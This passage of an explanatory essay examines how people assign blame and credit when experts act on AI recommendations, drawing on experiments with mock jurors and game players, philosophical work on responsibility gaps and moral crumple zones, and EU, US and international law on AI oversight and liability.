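Studies disagree partly because researchers asked participants different questions. When the human ordered the hacking, participants gave the human 82 points as a cause of the theft and the AI 62, a gap of 20. For blame, the gap was 39. Participants' estimates of how likely the theft would have been without the human and without the AI did not clearly differ. A researcher who asked only about causes would report that people saw the human and the AI as fairly similar, while one who asked only about blame would report a large difference.

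These answers are consistent, because something can cause harm without deserving blame, such as a burst tyre that causes a crash. "Responsibility" is more ambiguous, since it can mean causing the harm, deserving blame for it or having the job of preventing it. Participants in the bank studies may have meant that the employee had a duty to check the AI's work, not that the employee made the mistake.

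Another problem is that the slider in the bank study automatically gave the human every point that participants took from the AI. We therefore can't tell from the results whether participants thought an employee with an AI partner deserved more blame or just found it odd to hold a machine responsible. With separate scales, as in the hacking experiments, they could have blamed the AI less without blaming the human more.

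The same problem affects the explanations. Joo found that people who saw a more human-like mind in an AI blamed it more and held the humans involved less accountable. But in the fourth bank study, how much of a mind participants saw in the partner did not explain how they divided responsibility. Joo asked about real-life moral wrongs, while Nyilasy and colleagues asked participants to divide responsibility on a slider in a bank setting, so the two findings could both be correct. An organisation that surveys its staff after an accident should ask separately who caused it, who deserves blame and whose job it was to prevent it.

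### Credit for good results

People don't necessarily assign credit the same way they assign blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had right of way. An AI assistant, which was either on or off, could advise the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately on a scale from −100 to 100.

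When the driver crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant was on than if it was off (d = 0.54), and the assistant 47 points more responsible (d = 0.95). When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with the assistant on (d = 0.95) and the assistant's was 137 points higher (d = 3.49). When the assistant was on, it got far more credit than blame, with a rating 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed (d = 1.64). The driver's rating differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. Participants saw the assistant and the driver as about equally responsible for avoiding a crash, but held the driver much more responsible for having one.

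Participants did this even though they agreed that the assistant was a tool, and people don't usually praise tools. A follow-up with 194 new participants replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. They did not hold the device more responsible when it was on, but the driver's responsibility rating still fell by 17 points (d = 0.39), although the main statistical analysis did not confirm the drop. People may therefore hold a driver slightly less responsible when there is any kind of warning. The follow-up included only crashes, so it did not test whether an ordinary device would also get credit for a good outcome.

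Longin and colleagues compare this result to the way people see human advisers as more in control when things go well. People's judgments of the assistant may also be reasonable. The researchers describe the two outcomes as a warning that prevented the accident and one that did not. If the assistant gave a sound warning both times, it deserved credit for the first outcome and little blame for the second. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge an assistant whose advice was wrong, which matters most when a strategist follows a bad recommendation.

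Audiences may readily believe companies that credit their AI with a race win. A team risks overrating the model if people remember it for the wins and blame the strategist for the losses.

For *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced something useful or harmful with a standard language model, a personalised model trained further on that person's earlier work, or no AI. Participants generally gave users of the personalised model more credit for useful work than users of the standard one. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame for harmful work, except partly in China. British participants blamed users of either model more than people who had used no AI.

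A strategist whose past decisions helped train a model might likewise get more credit for its successes and no less blame for its failures. But the experiment was about producing content, where people may value effort and originality. When judging a pit call, they may care more about whether the strategist was right.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

The participants in these studies judged invented events and had nothing to lose. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) instead analysed data from 26 video game players who earned between $15 and $25 depending on their scores. Each player commanded a fleet in a simulated naval battle. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player had 30 seconds to decide how many of five aircraft to send to defend their own carrier and how many to attack the enemy's. One AI recommended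 a number for defence and another a number for attack. Players saw a final score at the end of each game.

Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several as soon as the enemy arrived. Attack timing affected the score less. After a bad game, however, many players delayed their attacks and left their defence unchanged. They were changing how they responded to the attack adviser, although the defence adviser's recommendations were lowering their scores more. Players also became more cautious overall after heavy defeats than after big wins (an effect size of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1).

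Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred this from how the players' strategies changed. A player who held back aircraft after a defeat may have wanted a reserve without blaming either AI. The live scoreboard also gave players some feedback during each game, so misplaced blame might be more common in a setting with no feedback until the end.

Blaming the wrong adviser makes it hard to learn from a loss. Suppose the defence adviser's recommendations lose 6 points a game and the attack adviser's lose 1. A player who overrules only the attack adviser can recover at most 1 point a game and keeps losing the other 6. The player now relies too little on the better adviser and still relies too much on the worse one.

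A good result afterwards can make the mistake look like the right decision. In this experiment, an easier game followed every hard one except the last, so scores would tend to rise after a hard game whatever the player changed. Races also vary in difficulty from week to week. If a team loses because of a bad weather forecast, replaces its tyre model and then wins on a dry track, it may conclude that the tyre model was to blame. The team can avoid this by checking each model against what it predicted, for example the tyre model against lap times and the weather model against rainfall, instead of judging both by the finishing position.

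### Do jurors reward doctors for following the model?

In medicine, several experiments have asked people to imagine serving on a jury. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356. In the story, an AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

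In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts often leave the decision to a jury.

| Participants | Standard dose advised: accepted, rejected | Unusual dose advised: accepted, rejected |
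|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77, 3.87 | 5.09, 4.55 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45, 4.74 | 5.16, 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24, 4.73 | 4.80, 4.94 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03, 5.31 | 6.07, 5.79 |

All four groups thought better of a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose than of one who rejected it. When the AI advised the unusual dose, no group clearly thought better of a doctor who rejected the advice than of one who accepted it, even though rejecting it meant giving the standard dose.

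Because rejecting one dose meant giving the other, we can also compare doctors who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support. In 2020, that support raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised it by only 0.68. In the American repeat, the figures were 0.42 and 0.29, so the AI's support again had the larger effect, but that effect was only about a third of its 2020 size. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the drop could also be due to the experiments using different recruitment companies and excluding different shares of participants.

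These stories involve harm, and Tobia and colleagues point out that whenever the doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice was right. Participants may therefore have been punishing the doctor for rejecting advice that would have worked, a form of outcome bias, rather than for overriding an AI as such. But real juries see a similarly one-sided sample. If a doctor overrides a model 100 times and is right 80 times, any lawsuit will probably come from the other 20. A doctor who worries mainly about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the model even when overriding it would be better for patients.

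Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants judged a radiologist who had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

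*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study, tested whether radiologists could disagree with an AI at less risk to themselves. Its 282 participants read about a patient who suffered permanent brain damage after a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without the AI. Given the number of participants, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the way the radiologist had worked.

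In Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), one of the researchers said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Reading a scan twice weakens that incentive but takes longer, as Bernstein, who worked on the research, acknowledged to AJMC (2026).

None of these mock jurors heard rival experts or discussed the case with other jurors, as a real jury would, and none of the stories involved a decision made in seconds. A dispatcher can't take the same call twice, but a racing team could record the strategist's plan before the strategist sees the model's advice, to show that the strategist had formed an independent view. The radiology result suggests that people might then judge a failed override less harshly, but nobody has tested this with a decision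 made under a deadline.

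## Who ought to answer for the outcome, and who does in law?

Experiments with mock jurors show whom people tend to blame, which may not be the person who deserves it. Philosophers usually hold that blame is fair only if the person had control over the act, including a real chance to do something else. The person must also have known what they were doing and what might follow, or have been at fault for not knowing. Courts apply similar tests when they decide whether someone was negligent, though some rules make a company liable without proof that anyone was careless.

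### A reviewer with 20 seconds

Suppose a reviewer has 20 seconds for each recommended target, as with Lavender, and about 18 of the 180 that arrive each hour are wrong. The reviewer can reject any target, and so has control in a narrow sense, but has no time to find out which ones are wrong. Blaming the reviewer for approving a wrong target would be unfair if nothing in the file looked odd, because the reviewer could not have known, but fair if the file included a clear warning sign, such as a photograph of a playground.

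The reviewer may still be to blame for taking part. Anyone who signs 180 approvals an hour knows that they have hardly checked what they are signing. They could report this or refuse to sign. How much blame they deserve for carrying on depends on what would have happened to them if they had refused and whether anyone would have listened.

The manager who set the pace doesn't know which targets are wrong either, but can work out that about 18 wrong ones will reach the reviewer every hour and that most will get through. The manager can also shorten the list or add reviewers, and has far longer than 20 seconds to decide. Both conditions therefore apply more fully to the manager than to the reviewer, even though only the reviewer opened the file. A manager who never asked for the error rate has no better excuse, because finding out was part of the job. If a senior officer demanded 1,000 strikes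 by morning and refused extra staff, much of the blame belongs to that officer.

The model's builder controls the data, the tests and the on-screen warnings, but usually not the number of reviewers. If the builder measured the 10 per cent error rate, reported it and advised half an hour's checking per target, it has a good defence when the customer allowed 20 seconds. It doesn't have a good defence if it never tested the system in realistic conditions or if it advertised 20-second approvals.

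### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which no person meets the conditions for fair blame. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns from experience follows rules that nobody wrote, and those rules may change while it is in use.
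3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot fully control or predict what it does.
4. For some of its acts, then, neither they nor anyone else is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons and adds the premise that fighting justly requires somebody who can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. Sparrow considers three candidates. The programmer may have warned everyone that the weapon would make choices of its own. The commander gave an order, but the order did not settle which target the weapon picked. The machine picked the target, but punishing something that cannot suffer makes no sense. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an adult to control fully but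 cannot fairly be blamed. If none of the three can fairly be held responsible, nobody is responsible, and using the weapon is wrong.

Critics of both arguments mostly dispute the idea that people must be able to predict a particular act to be answerable for it. A company that sells brakes knowing that one set in a thousand will fail cannot say which car will crash, but it is answerable for selling them. Likewise, a commander who uses a weapon known to misidentify 2 per cent of its targets has chosen to run that risk, and a designer who released it without measuring its error rate has also made a choice. Designers and commanders can therefore be answerable for building or using a system even if they could not foresee its individual mistakes.

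This reply does not cover every case. A system may fail in a way nobody had reason to expect, even if the builder tested it thoroughly and the commander stayed within the tested conditions. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller treat such a weapon like other engineered products, for which society sets a tolerable failure rate. If the rate is fair and the engineers have met it, there may be nobody to blame for the remaining failures. Sparrow's premise would still rule the weapon out, which is a demanding standard, since human soldiers also kill people through honest mistakes.

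*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such a mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts, the snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated the same enemy position, and Ramos gave the order to fire. The location was wrong, and two Rangers were wounded. Speaking to the commander immediately afterwards, Ramos took responsibility for the decision. Ramos may not deserve much blame, because all the sources agreed. But answering for a decision also involves explaining it, accepting the consequences and helping to put things right, and a commander can owe this even after a reasonable mistake.

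Matthias and Sparrow were writing about machines that act by themselves, but the responsibility gap they described remains when a system only recommends and a person must approve each action in 20 seconds with no independent information. That person barely meets the conditions for blame. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. A reviewer might be legally answerable for an approval that nobody could fairly blame them for, or a manager might deserve blame without having broken any law. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, thinks much of the current work on "responsible AI" misses this because it concentrates on legal compliance.

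### The moral crumple zone

When the people with the most control are hard to identify, blame can fall on whoever was closest to the failure. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

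One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had about four minutes to understand what was happening. They made serious mistakes, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then returned control to them at the most difficult moment. Blaming only the pilots leaves out the people who designed that arrangement.

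The same design can produce either problem. An inquiry may find nobody to blame if it recognises that the 20-second reviewer had no real chance to review the decision, and may blame the reviewer for everything if it doesn't. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) describes a related case in which a person is formally responsible for a judgment that an AI largely shaped and that the person could not explain or defend.

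However, a dispatcher who had two minutes, saw a clear warning and ignored it is not in a crumple zone, because they had both control and knowledge. An investigator can test for a crumple zone by asking what the operator could have done differently with the time, training and information they had. If a competent replacement would probably have made the same mistake, the main cause is how the work was arranged.

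### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two conditions for preventing such gaps. The tracking condition requires the system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to accept that they are morally responsible for its effects.

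The strike on the school in Minab shows how a process can fail the tracking condition even when people are involved throughout. American commanders had a reason not to strike schools, but the target list did not change when the site became a school. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each recommendation is a poor candidate for tracing because they understand so little about it. A commander who knew the system's error rate, chose where to use it and accepted responsibility would be a better candidate.

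A system can also meet both conditions without a person approving each action. A racing driver who pits during an agreed safety car window acts on the strategist's reasons, and the team can trace the decision to a strategist who understood the plan. If it starts to rain and the plan doesn't change, the system no longer meets the tracking condition.

The proposal is hard to apply because designers, commanders and civilians may have different reasons, and somebody has to decide whose count. A company can also meet the tracing condition on paper by naming a person who attended a course and signed a form. The tests under time pressure that Mysyshyn proposed to the human rights commission could expose this.

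### Credit and the achievement gap

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm identified the equivalent problem for credit in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2021). A good result is a person's achievement only if their own skill and effort brought it about, and it usually has to be difficult. If a machine does the difficult part, a valuable result may be nobody's achievement, and work may become less meaningful for the people who do it.

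A person can deserve blame for bad results without deserving much credit for good ones. A strategist who approves every recommendation without reading it deserves some blame when an obviously bad one loses the race, but hardly any credit when a good one wins it, because approving it took no skill.

The gap is smaller if people still do something difficult. A strategist may have chosen the model's goal, noticed that it had no input for rain, or known which five recommendations in 100 to reject. The engineers who built the model can also claim an achievement, although they may find it hard to say which win was theirs. An organisation that wants its experts to have work they can be proud of should leave them some decisions in which their skill changes the result.

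### What the EU requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, turns some of these ideas into legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that builds the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

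Under Article 26, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. For a large company, fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

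The duties would apply to only some of the decisions that experts and models make under time pressure. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating emergency calls and setting priorities for sending ambulances, police and firefighters, but not planning pit stops. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not apply to a military targeting tool.

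Emergency services don't have to comply yet either. The duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency dispatch, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

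Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision. A dispatch centre could train its staff, give them the authority to override the model and still leave them only a few seconds per call. A regulator might conclude that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that speed, but the Act does not settle the point.

### Who pays for the harm

The main new EU law on compensation for injured people is the product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, as the AI Act gives them no right to compensation. The directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. Manufacturers are liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products stay under the 1985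 directive, which did not mention software.

Suppose a defective model gives a cardiac arrest call a low priority, the dispatcher follows it, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient can claim against the model's manufacturer, which cannot reduce what it owes the patient because the dispatcher also made a mistake. The manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the ambulance service afterwards. This makes it harder to leave the dispatcher with the blame for the model's failure.

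The patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, which is difficult with a complex model. The directive therefore lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts must also presume a defect in some cases, for example if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Postponing the AI Act's duties may delay the benefit of this presumption, because claimants cannot rely on a breach of duties that do not yet apply.

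The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. A racing team that loses a championship because of a faulty tyre model cannot claim under it and would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI includes systems whose output can influence the physical or virtual world, so it covers a model that only makes recommendations.

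AB 316 still lets defendants argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault, so they are not automatically liable. They can therefore still use a version of Matthias's argument by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. A court would then have to decide whether the defendant needed to foresee the exact mistake or only that kind of mistake. The law also does not settle how a builder and a user should share the cost.

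### Weapons that choose and software that recommends

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires appropriate levels of human judgment. People who authorise or operate the weapons it covers must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive categorises weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can do both without further human action, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

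The directive covers some recommendations, because its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that find possible targets and suggest them to an operator. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably doesn't cover planning software such as Maven, which ranks targets for many different weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links intelligence to a strike as a weapon system in its own right.

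A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year afterwards. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. Congress may also write part of the policy into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

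The Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI apply more widely, including to tools that only identify targets, but carry less force. They come from a 2021 memo. The official who led a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, distinguished that memo from a binding instruction. The office surveyed officials from 10 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were still at an early stage. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

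International talks have concentrated on weapons that act alone. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a report on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The report describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". A tool that recommends a target and waits for approval does not by itself fit that description.

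The wording is less clear for networks. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to functionally integrated weapons and components, while the final report requires only that they operate together. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the final wording could include a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can feed data to an autonomous weapon. A recommendation tool might then be covered when it is connected to such a weapon, but not when it sends the same target to a human crew.

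The report's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the report calls for human judgment and control and for measures on responsibility and accountability. But negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Without traceable records, investigators would find it hard to establish who was responsible.

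The report is not a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the convention's members agreed in November to spend two years developing an instrument. They have no mandate to negotiate a binding one, though the experts can recommend making it binding. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the agenda "very narrow" because it leaves out much of the AI already used to generate targets (Rabechault and Zamora, *'A moral red line'?*).

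| Rule or text | Legal force | Does it reach systems that only recommend targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Pentagon policy | Yes, if they are part of a weapon system; separate planning software is probably outside |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | Guidance in a memo | Yes |
| Geneva report, September 2026 | Not binding | Not by themselves; possibly when linked to an autonomous weapon |
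| Existing law of war | Binding | Yes, through the duties of the people who use them |

The last row matters most for now. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The duty is the same whether the target came from an analyst or a model. Commanders can also be criminally responsible for failing to act if they knew, or in some circumstances should have known, that their forces were committing crimes. The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that allied countries word their AI policies differently but share the same underlying law.

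The difficult part is deciding what counts as feasible. A headquarters might argue that 20 seconds was all it could spare for each target. That defence is reasonable for a crew facing an incoming missile, but much weaker for a planned attack on a building, where the commander chose both the date and the length of the target list.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Financial regulators have already faced the problem of decisions too fast for anyone to review. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, started using new trading software. A technician had failed to copy it to one of eight servers, and no one had checked the work. The new software reused a setting that still switched on an abandoned function on that server. While handling 212 small customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than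 $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. Once trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which made things worse.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission brought its case against Knight under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls reasonably designed to stop mistaken orders and orders above preset financial limits. The controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and the broker's chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the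 findings. The commission issued its order against the firm and treated the technician's slip as something that a firm's controls should be able to catch.

Under this rule, the regulator looked at the controls the firm had set up beforehand. It did not have to decide whether anyone had meant to send a particular order or could have predicted it. Knight also remained bound by nearly all of the trades, since exchanges cancelled only those in a few stocks. A similar rule would make an ambulance service answerable for testing its alert threshold and acting on warnings, even if a supplier had built the model.

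The comparison has limits. A headquarters cannot cap the harm from a wrong strike as easily as a broker can set a maximum loss in dollars. Knight also lost its own money, which gave every other firm a strong reason to check its own software. When a targeting system fails, most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation, so the duty has to come with outside inspection and a way for victims to get compensation.

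### What a fair arrangement needs

Someone with real authority has to answer for each kind of decision, and everyone involved should know beforehand who that is. Ye proposes checkpoints at which a named person must be able to explain a judgment, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. A strategist can do this for one pit call, but no single person can do it for every file on a list of 1,000 targets, so a commander should also answer for the length of the list, the number of reviewers and the decision to accept a given error rate. Authority has to include the power to slow the work down, because a reviewer who can reject a target but cannot ask for more time has only part of the control needed to be blamed fairly.

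The named person also needs time to use that authority. An organisation can measure how long a competent reviewer takes to find planted errors and make that the minimum for each check. If that leaves more checks than the reviewers can do, the manager has to cut some, add staff, or accept responsibility in writing for what the reviewers will miss. When a decision can't wait, as with a pit-stop call or missile defence, most of the responsibility should lie with whoever approved the rules in advance. The person at the screen should answer only for what they could notice and do in a few seconds.

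Finally, there has to be a record of what people knew when they decided. Besides the forecasts and override reasons needed to score decisions, it should show which warnings were on the screen and how long the file was open. This protects a strategist whose good decision turned out badly and exposes a reviewer who ignored a clear warning. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose, since an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the product liability directive.

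Ye points out that a log cannot show whether someone understood a judgment and made it their own. Staff may also avoid the logged system if they fear the log will count against them. The log also has to cover decisions by people who never use the system. If it contains every click by the reviewer but not the manager's decision to allow 20 seconds per target, an investigator who relies on it will probably blame the reviewer.
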